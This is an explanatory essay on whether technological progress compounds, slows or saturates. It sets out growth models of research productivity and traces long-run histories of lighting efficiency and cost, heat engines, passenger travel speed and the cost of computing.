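# Two centuries of technological progress: whether it compounds, slows or saturates

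## How progress is measured and what it means for it to compound or saturate

Technological progress is improvement in what people can do with given resources, such as getting more light from a unit of energy, more grain from a hectare, or more calculation for a dollar. Historians and economists have recorded such improvement for many technologies. A few of these records go back to about 1825, and some include a count of the research behind the improvement. The broadest record is income. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, while the number of people looking for new ideas has multiplied, according to Charles I. Jones (2022) in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. These two trends don't show what would happen if the research workforce stopped growing, or if it suddenly grew much faster because machines took over research work, a prospect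 Jones also discusses. The outcome in either case depends on how much harder each advance becomes after the earlier ones, and on whether progress has a limit.

### Shapes of growth

Write A for the level of a technology, A₀ for its starting level and t for the years since the start.

| Shape | Level after t years | What happens from year to year |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding (exponential) growth | A₀ × e^(g × t) | The percentage gain stays at g, so the absolute gain gets larger |
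| Additive (linear) growth | A₀ + c × t | The absolute gain stays at c, so the percentage gain falls |
| Saturation | K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1) × e^(−k × t)) | Gains shrink towards zero as the level nears a ceiling, K |
| Accelerating growth | A₀ / (1 − g × t) | The percentage gain itself rises |

The saturation formula is the logistic curve, the best-known S-curve, and k sets its steepness. Many other curves also have ceilings. The acceleration formula is also one of a family. Under it, a technology that starts out growing 2 percent a year doubles in 25 years and becomes infinite in year 50. No real technology can follow it for long, so at most it describes a phase. Growth may also speed up simply because more people work on a technology. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if growth keeps speeding up while all outside inputs stay fixed.

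Whether progress looks additive or compounding depends on the unit used to measure it. Stockfish's developers report the strength of their open-source chess program in Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research group Epoch AI, converts Elo gains into savings of computing power, with 100 points equivalent to about a doubling of efficiency. A program that gained 100 points every year would therefore show both additive growth in rating and compounding growth in efficiency. The survey's rule is to choose the unit in which exponentially growing research effort should eventually produce exponentially growing output.

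A whole economy has no natural unit for measuring technological progress, so economists use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. In the standard version, output equals TFP × capital^a × labour^(1 − a), where a is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. If output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, and a is one third, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth, labour for about 0.7 and TFP for the remaining 1.3.

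TFP is thus a remainder, and only a rough measure of technology. Charles I. Jones splits it into the stock of ideas and a term for misallocation, meaning workers and capital used where they produce less than they could. He points to Italy and Spain, where TFP fell for two decades although the stock of ideas clearly did not. Errors in the output figures also end up in the remainder. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that China's TFP grew 3.6 percent a year from 1978 to 2004 and another that puts growth near zero. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about how much China was producing in 1978.

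### Why ideas can keep incomes growing

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use gets in the way of another's. An hour of a surgeon's time, for example, goes to one patient. Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Charles I. Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. The therapy is a recipe of water, sugar, salts and a few cheap minerals that saves children with diarrhoea, and any number of parents can use it at once.

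Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, illustrated the consequences with a firm that makes disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. If it had also doubled the engineering time and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, doubling every input would have tripled the storage it produced. Production therefore has constant returns to scale in factories and workers, and increasing returns when ideas are counted as an input too.

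One more computer makes one more worker productive, so income per person depends on computers per person, and adding computers brings diminishing returns. But one new spreadsheet program can help every office worker, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. Someone must still pay for the design, and in Romer's model a patent lets the inventor sell above the cost of production. Rivals can't legally copy the product, but they can read the patent and learn from it, so ideas are only partly excludable.

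For the production of ideas themselves Romer wrote

dA/dt = delta × H × A,

where H is the skilled labour in research and delta a constant. Divide both sides by A and the growth rate comes out as delta × H. A research staff of constant size then produces the same percentage growth for ever. Romer was frank that this followed from making new ideas proportional to A, and wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". Whether research opportunities were petering out he treated as an empirical question, on which he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

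Charles I. Jones's 2019 review finds two faults with that equation. First, the equation assumes that a constant research staff yields exponential growth, so nonrivalry isn't needed to explain sustained growth. Growth in the model would continue forever even if knowledge were a rival good, like machinery. Second, the equation implies that growth rates should have soared, because research staffs have grown enormously, but growth rates have been roughly stable.

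### The law of motion

Charles I. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept Romer's account of ideas and gave up the proportionality. Economists now usually write the result as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = theta × A^(−beta) × I^lambda.

The left side is the percentage growth rate of the technology. I is research effort, and theta is a constant. Beta measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as the technology advances, and is zero if gains become no harder. Lambda measures how much faster progress becomes when effort rises at a given moment. If lambda is below one, doubling effort less than doubles the growth rate, because laboratories duplicate each other's work or because the newest recruits are less able.

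The steady growth rate takes a few lines to derive. Take logarithms of both sides:

log(growth rate of A) = log(theta) − beta × log(A) + lambda × log(I).

In steady growth the left side does not change, so the changes on the right must cancel. The logarithm of A rises each year by its growth rate, g_A, and that of I by its growth rate, g_I. Hence

beta × g_A = lambda × g_I, or g_A = (lambda/beta) × g_I = r × g_I.

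The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the percentage gain in technology that accompanies each 1 percent rise in effort. If lambda is 1 and beta is 3, effort must grow by 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years, for technology to grow by 1 percent a year. Progress can compound even if research keeps getting harder, as long as effort compounds too. Over a very long run, effort can grow only as fast as the population, since the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100 percent.

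Beta also determines how long an increase in research effort speeds up growth. Suppose a technology is growing at its steady rate of 1 percent a year, and a permanent increase in the share of people doing research raises that to 2 percent. The extra growth fades as researchers use up the easier ideas. On Charles I. Jones's 2022 figures, half of it is gone after 14 years if beta is 3, and after 203 years if beta is 0.2, which is so slow that people living through the faster growth would think it was permanent.

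### Two meanings of "constant returns"

If effort is constant and beta is zero, the law gives a constant percentage gain every year, as in Romer's model. If beta is one, the A on the left cancels against the A on the right and leaves dA/dt = theta × I^lambda, a constant addition every year. People describe both cases as constant returns to research, although they are quite different. A laboratory that adds ten units of performance every year with the same staff has constant productivity when measured in units added, but falling productivity when measured in percentage gains.

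Much of the disagreement over whether ideas are "getting harder to find" depends on this choice. The phrase comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Charles I. Jones and colleagues count an idea as a proportional improvement. Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, asked in a *Should-Read* comment on their work why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly conceded the point in the 2017 working-paper version, where they wrote that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They defend their definition on the grounds that growth theory commonly uses it and that patent counts for most of the twentieth century fit it.

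How much the choice of benchmark matters depends on beta. When beta is between zero and one, percentage gains get harder while absolute gains get easier, so whether progress is getting harder depends on which is measured. When beta is above one, both get harder. Published estimates range from about 0.2 for computer chips to about 3 for the American economy and 6 or 7 for some crops. The choice of benchmark therefore changes the conclusion for chips but not for the economy as a whole.

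### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

A positive beta slows growth, but it does not stop it. With constant effort the law has an exact solution,

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + beta × g × t)^(1/beta),

where g is the initial growth rate. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, arrived at the same formula from another direction, as a general definition of regular growth. It tends to exponential growth as beta goes to zero, gives additive growth at one and something slower than additive above one. A negative beta turns it explosive. For every positive beta the growth rate sinks towards zero, and yet the level passes any number one cares to name, given time. Their target was the habit among growth theorists of treating anything short of exponential growth as stagnation.

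A ceiling calls for a different equation, in which growth stops at a finite level. Some technologies plainly have a ceiling, such as lamps, which cannot turn more than all of their electricity into light. But a record of slowing growth does not show that a ceiling is near. In the following made-up example, effort stays constant, the level starts at 1 and growth starts at 2 percent a year. The last column is a logistic curve with the same start and a ceiling of 2.

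| Year | beta = 0 | beta = 1 | beta = 3 | S-curve, ceiling 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 54.6 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 2,981 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

A century is more than enough to distinguish compounding from the other curves, but it barely separates the curve with beta at 3, which has no ceiling, from the S-curve, which has one. Over the first hundred years the two differ by at most about 11 percent, and in year 100 they differ by less than 3 percent. Adjusting the S-curve's ceiling and steepness would bring them even closer. Very precise yearly data would help, because by year 100 the S-curve is growing at about 0.07 percent a year and the beta-3 curve at about 0.29 percent, but few historical series are that precise. By year 400 the two curves are far enough apart to distinguish easily.

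When beta is high, progress can become very slow even though it has no ceiling. Under constant effort, each doubling takes 2^beta times as long as the one before, or eight times as long when beta is 3. The technology in the table needs 117 years for its first doubling and over 900 for its second. It reaches ten times its starting level after about 16,650 years.

All of this also assumes that beta stays constant. Charles I. Jones sees no obvious reason why it should, and compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins may alternate with poor ones and the total is finite. Ideas could even become easier to find until they suddenly ran out, in which case past data would not show that the limit was near.

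### Measuring effort and research productivity

Estimating beta requires data on research effort over time. Bloom and colleagues divide the yearly growth rate of some output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the research effort behind it to get research productivity. The method is simple enough to apply to chips, crops, medicines, firms and whole economies. If beta were zero, research productivity would stay constant. In almost every case they examined, it fell while effort rose.

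They measure effort as spending on research and development divided by the wage of skilled workers, which they take from the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is an "effective number of researchers", the number of people the money could have hired. The working paper illustrates why the division matters with a field that always employs 1,000 researchers and always grows by 2 percent a year. As the economy gets richer, their pay doubles, and so does the research budget. Growth per dollar halves, so someone looking only at dollars would conclude that ideas had become harder to find, although the same number of researchers was producing the same growth. Dividing by the wage removes this error. The measure also includes spending on equipment and materials, which a head count would miss, and gives less weight to less able recruits, provided that employers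 pay them less.

The four economists set lambda to 1 for their main results. They argue that wages already correct for declining average talent, and that duplication should matter less when effort grows gradually than when it jumps. With lambda at 1 and steady growth, beta equals the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of output. A lower lambda shrinks the estimate of beta but doesn't change its sign.

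The method has blind spots, some of which its inventors point out themselves:

- Advances in one field often come from another. A discovery in materials science may improve chips without appearing in any chip maker's budget. Bloom and colleagues reply that such help would raise measured research productivity, while they find it falling. That answers the worry only if the outside help did not dry up over the period.
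- If early records miss more research than later ones, effort seems to rise faster than it did, and the fall in research productivity looks too steep.
- As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less exceptional. Graduate pay then understates the rise in the price of a given researcher, and again effort seems to grow too fast. A check with income per person in place of graduate pay gave similar results.
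- Much inventive work never counts as research. Charles I. Jones mentions the effort of starting a new firm, and notes that most measured research takes place in manufacturing, which employs under a tenth of American workers.

The method also favours technologies with clear boundaries. The price of light was an obvious candidate, with one of the longest records of any technology. But generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and Bloom and his co-authors dropped the case because they could not build a research series that covered them all. Studying technologies one at a time could also miss growth that comes from opening new ones, as when electric power followed steam, so they ran the same calculation for the whole American economy and found that research productivity fell there too.

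### Why beta and lambda are hard to pin down

The law of motion has three unknowns, theta, beta and lambda, so solving for them exactly takes at least four observations of the technology. In practice it takes many more, because real data are noisy. According to Erdil and colleagues, the length of the series is often the lesser problem.

It is hard to decide what counts as the input. For chess programs, effort might mean the few people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count starts from almost nothing and grows much faster than the broad one, which makes r look smaller. Computing power for experiments may matter as much as people do. Researchers could choose the measure of effort that best explains the output, but the survey reports that often no measure does significantly better than leaving effort out altogether.

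A more serious problem is that effort and technology tend to rise together, which makes lambda and beta hard to estimate separately. Suppose effort grows by a steady 5 percent a year and the technology by a steady 1.5 percent. Then r is 0.3, and nothing more can be estimated from the data. A lambda of 1 with a beta of 3.3 fits perfectly, and so does a lambda of 0.6 with a beta of 2. If effort doubled overnight and then went on growing as before, the technology's growth rate would at first double with a lambda of 1, but rise by only about half with a lambda of 0.6. In both cases the technology would eventually be about 23 percent above its old path, because r determines the size of the eventual gain. How soon the gain arrives depends on the separate values of beta and lambda, so both are needed to predict what a sudden surge of research would do within ten years.

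The American data come close to this bad case. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between the TFP and effort series that Bloom and his co-authors used. They reckon that this makes 67 years of observations only about as useful as three for separating beta from lambda. Their fit gave a beta of 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and a lambda of 1.3 (standard error 0.8). They could estimate the ratio of lambda to beta much more precisely, at about 0.25 (standard error 0.06), but only by assuming that lambda is positive.

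That assumption is the weak point, because the data do not rule out a lambda of zero at the usual level of significance. If lambda and beta are both zero, the law reduces to growth at a constant rate that does not depend on researchers. The American data fit that model about as well as one in which ideas get harder to find and a growing number of researchers makes up for it. According to the survey, anyone who believes research drives productivity must believe it on other grounds.

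This seems right about the statistics but less damaging than it sounds. Few people doubt that chip density would have stopped rising if every chip engineer had gone home, and failing to detect an effect in two smooth trends is weak evidence that there is none. If lambda is well above zero, the positive beta and the estimate of r both stand, as Erdil and colleagues accept. The usual assumption that lambda is exactly 1 remains doubtful. Two reviews of earlier estimates, both by Neves and Sequeira and cited in the survey, found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers and only weakly diminishing returns to a growing stock of ideas. That pattern suggests a lower lambda and a lower beta than the figures now in common use. More years of smoothly rising budgets will not settle the matter. Episodes in which effort rose or fell sharply while the technology followed a different path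 would be far more informative.

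## Lamps, engines and vehicles since 1825

Physics limits how efficient lamps and heat engines can be, so how much each can still improve can be calculated. A heat engine, which turns heat from steam or burning gas into work, has to discard part of that heat, and its operating temperatures determine how much. Physics limits the speed of vehicles far less tightly, and passenger travel stopped getting faster long before it came close to that limit. Nobody has counted the researchers behind these technologies over two centuries, so their histories can show the shape of progress but can't be used to estimate beta.

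### How each kind of lamp levelled off

In the mid-1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus burned 9 kg of wood in an open fire and measured the light with a Minolta light meter. He then measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. He did these experiments, described in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, for *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* (Nordhaus, 1996), a history of lighting since Babylonian times.

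The usual measure of a lamp's efficiency is lumens per watt. A lumen is a unit of light weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye, and a candle gives about 13 lumens. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists Nordhaus's results for several older light sources, all far less efficient than electric lamps: 0.002 lumens per watt for a wood fire, 0.06 for a sesame-oil lamp, 0.10 for a candle of spermaceti (a wax from sperm whales) and 0.25 for early town gas.

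| Lamp | Lumens per watt | Main obstacle to going higher |
|---|---|---|
| Candle | 0.03 in 1700, 0.08 in 1900 | Most of the flame's energy leaves as heat |
| Gas | 0.07 in 1800, 0.9 in 1950 | The same |
| Filament bulb | 2.6 in 1883, 14 in 1990 | The filament melts |
| Compact fluorescent | 68 in 1992 | Loss in turning ultraviolet into visible light |
| White LED | 35 around 2006, over 200 by 2021 | Loss in turning blue light into other colours |

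The candle and gas figures are British averages from Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, and the figures for filament and fluorescent bulbs come from Nordhaus. The figures for LEDs (light-emitting diodes) come from a US Department of Energy review, *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities* (Pattison, Hansen and colleagues, 2022).

An old technology can make some of its largest gains after its replacement has appeared. In 1891, when electric bulbs had been on sale for a decade, the Vienna opera house installed the first gas mantles, meshes of metal oxide that glow brightly in a flame while giving off little infrared. Mantles raised the efficiency of gas lighting about fivefold, to 2.2 lumens per watt, according to *Historical perspective on the physics of artificial lighting* (Weisbuch, 2018). Gas with a mantle was cheaper to install and run than electric lighting, and it stayed competitive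 well into the first half-century of electric lighting.

The filament bulb shows most clearly why improvement in a technology slows. A hot wire emits mainly infrared. At 2,800 kelvin (about 2,500 °C), only 6 percent of the energy that an ideal glowing body radiates is visible light, which gives 15 lumens per watt (Murphy 2013, *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*). A hotter filament would give more light per watt, but tungsten melts at 3,422 °C. Manufacturers had reached nearly 10 lumens per watt by the 1920s, then gained only about half a percent a year for roughly seventy years. Even a filament that never melted would reach at most 96 lumens per watt, at a temperature hotter than the surface of the sun.

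Fluorescent lamps got past that limit because they don't rely on heat. An electric current excites mercury atoms, the atoms emit ultraviolet light, and a coating on the glass turns it into visible light. In an LED, a semiconductor emits blue light directly and a coating converts part of it to yellow and red. At a standard test current, cool-white LEDs rose from about 85 to 185 lumens per watt in the decade to 2020, about 8 percent a year. Pattison and colleagues fitted S-curves to the record and projected 228 lumens per watt for 2025, 246 for 2030 and 250 for 2050. LED professional (2025) reported that the manufacturer Bridgelux advertised outdoor LEDs at 200 to 230 lumens per watt in December 2025, though Bridgelux chose the operating conditions.

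The 250 lumens per watt in that projection is a practical limit for mass-produced LEDs with a coating, and laboratories have already exceeded it. The manufacturer Cree demonstrated 231 in May 2011, according to *Cree smashes white LED record* (2011), and 303 in 2014. Forecasts of when ordinary products would reach the limit have been too early. The Department of Energy expected this by about 2020, according to *R&D Challenges*, a page archived in 2012. One possible successor would mix light from red, green, blue and amber LEDs instead of using a coating. Pattison and colleagues put its potential at about 330 lumens per watt, but green and amber LEDs are still inefficient, and in 2020 such mixtures reached only 138.

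The absolute maximum is 683 lumens per watt, for pure green light at the wavelength to which the eye is most sensitive. For white light, the maximum depends on how faithfully the light must show colours. Murphy gets 250 to 370 for continuous spectra, depending on how much of the deep red and deep blue they leave out. Pattison and colleagues use about 414 for a lossless source with reasonable colour. Reaching a value that high requires a few precisely chosen wavelengths, and Murphy notes that in one four-colour design the colours become unacceptable if the strengths of the individual components drift by about 10 percent.

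Lamp efficiency doubled about eleven times between the spermaceti candle and a commercial LED at 230 lumens per watt. If the ceiling is 414 lumens per watt, efficiency cannot double again, because the LED is already more than halfway there.

### What light costs

Households care about the cost of light, which also depends on fuel and electricity prices. The longest record is *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2005), which covers Britain. It gives the price of a million lumen-hours, about as much light as a 60-watt filament bulb produces in seven weeks of continuous use.

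| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (£, at 2000 prices) | Average lumens per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 19,875 | 0.019 |
| 1750 | 13,690 | 0.029 |
| 1800 | 6,630 | 0.036 |
| 1850 | 1,175 | 0.19 |
| 1900 | 276 | 0.5 |
| 1950 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 2000 | 1.7 | 25 |

Before 1750 the price of lighting drifted up and down, and a tax on candles helped to raise it in the early eighteenth century. It then fell by about 3 percent a year through the nineteenth century, more than 6 percent a year from 1900 to 1950 and 3.5 percent a year from 1950 to 2000. Progress compounded at an uneven pace, and was fastest when electricity replaced flames.

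The series is useful mainly for orders of magnitude. Much of the early evidence comes from the accounts of a few institutions in southern England, and Fouquet and Pearson warn against reading much into year-to-year changes. Our World in Data uses a later version that puts the medieval price at £34,000, compared with £19,875 in the table, and the 2023 price at £2.15.

The efficiency column also overstates the gains from electric lighting, because it counts only the energy that reaches the lamp, not the coal wasted at the power station. Average efficiency appears to rise 23-fold between 1900 and 1950. If power stations turned about a fifth of their coal's energy into electricity in 1950, the gain measured from the coal was closer to fivefold. The price column does not have this problem, because customers paid for the wasted coal in their electricity bills.

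Nordhaus expressed the price of light in working time. For an American worker, 1,000 lumen-hours cost 5.4 hours of labour in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992. According to the BBC, 60 hours of work would keep a bright bulb burning for ten days in 1900, more than five months in 1920 and ten years in 1990. A couple of years later, with compact fluorescent bulbs, it was 52 years. The labour cost of light fell 45,000-fold between 1800 and 1992. More efficient lamps, from the spermaceti candle to the compact fluorescent bulb, account for a factor of about 680, and cheaper energy and higher wages account for most of the rest.

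### Why price indices missed the gain

A price index follows the prices of things people buy, such as candles, lamp oil or electricity, but it can miss the savings when buyers switch from one to another. According to Weisbuch, gas lighting cost about a quarter as much as oil lighting when it arrived. If a statistician tracks the price of lamp oil until the switch and the price of gas afterward, joining the two series so that the index does not jump, the index records no fall, even though the household now pays about 75 percent less for its light. The index also misses the switches to kerosene, filament bulbs and fluorescent lamps, each of which brought the largest fall in the cost of light in its period.

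Nordhaus compared a conventional price index for light with his own price per lumen-hour. He found that the conventional index had overstated the growth in the price of light since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

Fouquet and Pearson's British tables point to a gap of similar size. The price of lighting fuels fell about sixfold between 1800 and 2000, while the price of light fell about 3,900-fold. A unit of energy for transport cost about 90 times as much in 2000 as it had in the early nineteenth century, because petrol and diesel are more expensive than the oats fed to horses. Yet over roughly the same period, the cost of carrying a passenger one kilometre fell about fiftyfold.

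The error is large for lighting, but its effect on measured growth of the whole economy is less clear. Weisbuch puts lighting at 1 to 2 percent of European incomes until 1950. An index that misses a factor of 1,000 over 200 years overstates inflation in lighting by about 3.5 percentage points a year. At a budget share of 1 percent, that overstates overall inflation by only about 0.035 points a year. Nordhaus's result matters for national income only if many other products have improved in ways that indices also miss. He chose lighting because illumination itself has stayed the same since Babylon. Few other products allow such a clean comparison. Feldstein (2017), in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity*, argues that official statistics do understate real growth, but lighting alone cannot show by how much.

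### Heat engines and the Carnot limit

Fouquet and Pearson also give the thermal efficiency of steam engines, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes useful work. It was 0.5 percent in 1750, 4.6 percent in 1800, 10 percent in 1850, 15 percent in 1900 and 20 percent in 1950. After 1800 the growth was additive, at about 5 percentage points every half-century, so the percentage growth rate fell from about 1.6 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century to 0.6 percent in the first half of the twentieth.

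In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot explained why no heat engine can turn all its heat into work. An engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and releases the rest at a low temperature. In modern terms, the largest possible share is

efficiency = 1 − Tcold/Thot,

with both temperatures in kelvin, which start at absolute zero. An engine of Watt's time took steam at roughly 100 °C (373 K) and condensed it at perhaps 40 °C (313 K). Its limit was 1 − 313/373, or 16 percent. An engine with 4.6 percent efficiency was therefore already more than a quarter of the way to the best that such steam allowed. Much of the later progress came from raising the limit itself, with boilers and metals that could stand hotter steam at higher pressure.

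Today's best engines for making electricity are combined-cycle power stations. Burning gas drives a first turbine, and the exhaust, still at more than 600 °C, boils water for a second. Suppose the gas turbine turns 43 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity and the steam turbine turns 37 percent of what is left. Together they reach

0.43 + 0.37 × (1 − 0.43) = 0.64.

The best gas-fired power stations convert about 64 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, on the usual accounting, which leaves out the heat carried off by water vapour in the exhaust. The gas enters the turbine at around 1,600 °C (1,873 K), and the surroundings are at about 15 °C (288 K). For these temperatures, Carnot's formula gives a maximum efficiency of 1 − 288/1,873, or 85 percent, so it seems that output per unit of fuel could still rise by a third.

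The real margin is smaller because the formula assumes that all the heat enters at the top temperature. In a gas turbine, the burning fuel heats air that starts at perhaps 480 °C, so the heat enters at a thermodynamic average of about 1,230 K. This lowers the limit to roughly 77 percent. A machine that reached this limit would get only about a fifth more electricity from the same gas.

Raising an engine's top temperature improves its maximum efficiency by less and less. Going from 1,600 to 2,000 °C would raise the simple Carnot limit only from 85 to 87 percent. It would also require better turbine blades, which already need ceramic coatings and internal cooling to survive in gas hotter than their melting point. Hotter flames also produce more nitrogen oxides, which regulators restrict. Fuel cells turn fuel into electricity without first making heat, so Carnot's formula does not apply to them,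 but they still cannot deliver more energy than they take in. The rise from 0.5 to 64 percent efficiency is seven doublings, and an eighth would exceed 100 percent.

### Faster travel, until 1958

| Year | Vehicle | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 | *Locomotion*, opening day of the Stockton and Darlington Railway | up to about 24 |
| 1829 | *Rocket*, at the Rainhill trials | about 48 |
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 airliner, cruising | about 300 |
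| 1938 | *Mallard*, the steam record | 203 |
| 1958 | Boeing 707, cruising | about 900 |
| 1976 | Concorde, cruising | about 2,180 |
| 2026 | Long-haul airliners, cruising | about 900 |

A stagecoach in 1825 averaged perhaps 15 km/h. From *Locomotion* that year to the Boeing 707 in 1958, the top speed open to ordinary passengers grew by about 2.7 percent a year. If that growth had continued, airliners would now cruise at nearly 6,000 km/h. Apart from Concorde, they have not become faster since 1958. Cars have not gained much speed either, since motorway limits in most countries have stood at 110 to 130 km/h for decades. Trains are an exception, with regular services at up to 350 km/h in China. Average travel speeds also kept rising after 1958 as more people began using cars and planes.

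Physics limits the speed of travel around the earth. At about 28,000 km/h a vehicle is in orbit, and to go faster at the same height it would need a constant downward push. Astronauts have travelled at that speed, about thirty times that of an airliner, since 1961. Other obstacles, which arise partly from physics, stopped passenger jets at 900 km/h.

Shock waves form as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and drag rises steeply. A subsonic jumbo jet generates about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag, while Concorde at twice the speed of sound generated about 7. It therefore burned several times as much fuel per passenger, and it had only about 100 seats to spread its costs over. The shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, three years before Concorde's first commercial service. Only British Airways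 and Air France flew Concorde regularly, with 14 aircraft between them. One crashed near Paris in 2000, and both airlines retired their fleets in 2003.

Cost seems to have limited Concorde more than the ban on supersonic flight over land. The London to New York route is almost entirely over water and has many rich travellers, but Concorde still needed very high fares there, and only British Airways and Air France bought it. Noise rules made the cost problem worse by shrinking the market, which left fewer aircraft over which to spread the development costs.

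The American ban on supersonic flight over land may soon end, which would provide a better test. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. The American company Boom Supersonic had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound that January, and NASA's X-59, designed to replace the boom with a soft thump, first flew in October 2025. As of December 2026, no supersonic airliner is in service. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would cruise at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde. If airlines can fly such aircraft over land and still do not buy them, cost will be the obvious explanation.

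Demand for speed also weakens as speed increases, because each doubling saves half as much time as the previous one. A 5,500 km flight takes about six hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves three hours, and doubling it again saves an hour and a half. Faster flight also doesn't reduce the time passengers spend queuing at the airport.

Meanwhile, travel kept getting cheaper. In Fouquet and Pearson's series, the cost per passenger-kilometre fell by more than a third between 1950 and 2000, and British passenger travel nearly quadrupled. (Their figures for the energy efficiency of transport are much less believable, since they imply that moving one passenger one kilometre in 1900 took about 40 kg of coal.) Although no faster airliner followed, flying kept improving in ways that speed figures don't show. Aircraft makers worked on fuel use, safety and noise, and new airliners burn over 40 percent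 less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of 1970.

### Whether a chain of S-curves can compound for ever

Lighting looks like the best case for endless succession. Each lamp flattened out, and the next one carried on from a higher level. If every successor raises the ceiling by a factor m and takes over T years after the last, the chain as a whole grows at a rate of

g = ln(m)/T.

A fivefold improvement every 50 years, for example, averages 3.2 percent a year for as long as a successor arrives every 50 years and is five times better than the last.

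The efficiency gain from each new type of lamp has shrunk since the filament bulb. By the latest figure for each type, gas lamps were 11 times as efficient as candles, filament bulbs 16 times as efficient as gas, compact fluorescent bulbs about 5 times as efficient as filament bulbs, and an LED producing 230 lumens per watt 3.4 times as efficient as compact fluorescents. Whatever replaces that LED can be at most 1.8 times as efficient. A series of S-curves that all improve the same measure must end at that measure's physical limit. No one could have seen this limit in the record up to 2000, because efficiency was still growing quickly. Finding it took a calculation from the physics of light and the sensitivity of the eye.

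New technologies don't replace old ones on a fixed schedule either. Fouquet (2016), in *Historical energy transitions*, finds that a new energy technology can win its first customers at a higher price if it offers something the old one lacks, and that resistance from declining industries can hold it back. Electric light, for example, needed no flame in the room. Concorde was faster than other airliners, but too few passengers would pay for the speed.

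A new method can sometimes get past an efficiency limit by doing the job differently. By Fouquet and Pearson's figures, the efficiency of British home heating rose from 11 percent in 1800 to 86 percent in 2000. A boiler can never exceed 100 percent, but a heat pump, which brings in heat from outside, delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Something similar may be possible in lighting. According to Pattison and colleagues, well under 1 percent of the light from lamps in buildings reaches anyone's eye. Lamps that put light only where people are looking could in principle save far more energy than a perfect LED, though the saving would not show up in lumens per watt.

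People probably would not pay much for that. By 2000, according to Weisbuch, the British were spending only 0.17 percent of their income on light. Yet Fouquet and Pearson estimate in *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006) that each person was using about 6,500 times as much light as in 1800. They also warn against extending past trends, partly because demand may saturate. With spending at 0.17 percent of income, even free light would raise real incomes by less than a fifth of a percent. Further gains in living standards have to come mostly from other products, including some that did not exist when the lamp began to improve. Nordhaus later built a similar long series for one of them, computing, which is much further from its known physical limits.

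## Computers and chips

The cost of computing has fallen far more than the cost of light. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured both by tracking what a fixed amount of the service cost. He collected the speed and cost of 253 devices and methods, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing is roughly the arithmetic a person does by hand in one second, assuming that person takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. A million units is 278 hours of arithmetic by hand.

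| Period | Cost of a million units (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| By hand, 1850 | 458 |
| Late nineteenth century | 146 |
| 1900–1939 | 92 |
| 1940–1949 | 26 |
| 1960–1969 | 0.034 |
| 1980–1989 | 0.000047 |
| 2000–2006 | 0.00000000014 |

Each figure is the median for the machines of its period.

### The break in the 1940s

Mechanical calculators made little difference for a long time. Fewer than 1,000 existed when the industry began to grow rapidly in the 1870s. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk was six times as fast with an adding machine as with a pencil. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four out of five rounds of a contest in Tokyo. Until the Second World War, computing improved by around 3 percent a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the average for the whole economy.

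The trend in the cost of computation broke in about 1944. The cost then fell by 31 percent a year until 1980 and by 47 percent a year from 1980 to 2006. (Nordhaus states these as logarithmic rates of 37 and 64 percent.) The calculators of 1900–39 completed less than one step a second, because their wheels and levers had to move. The median machine of the 1940s, built from relays or vacuum tubes, completed 25,000 a second. Progress slowed in the 1970s, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and sped up again after 1985.

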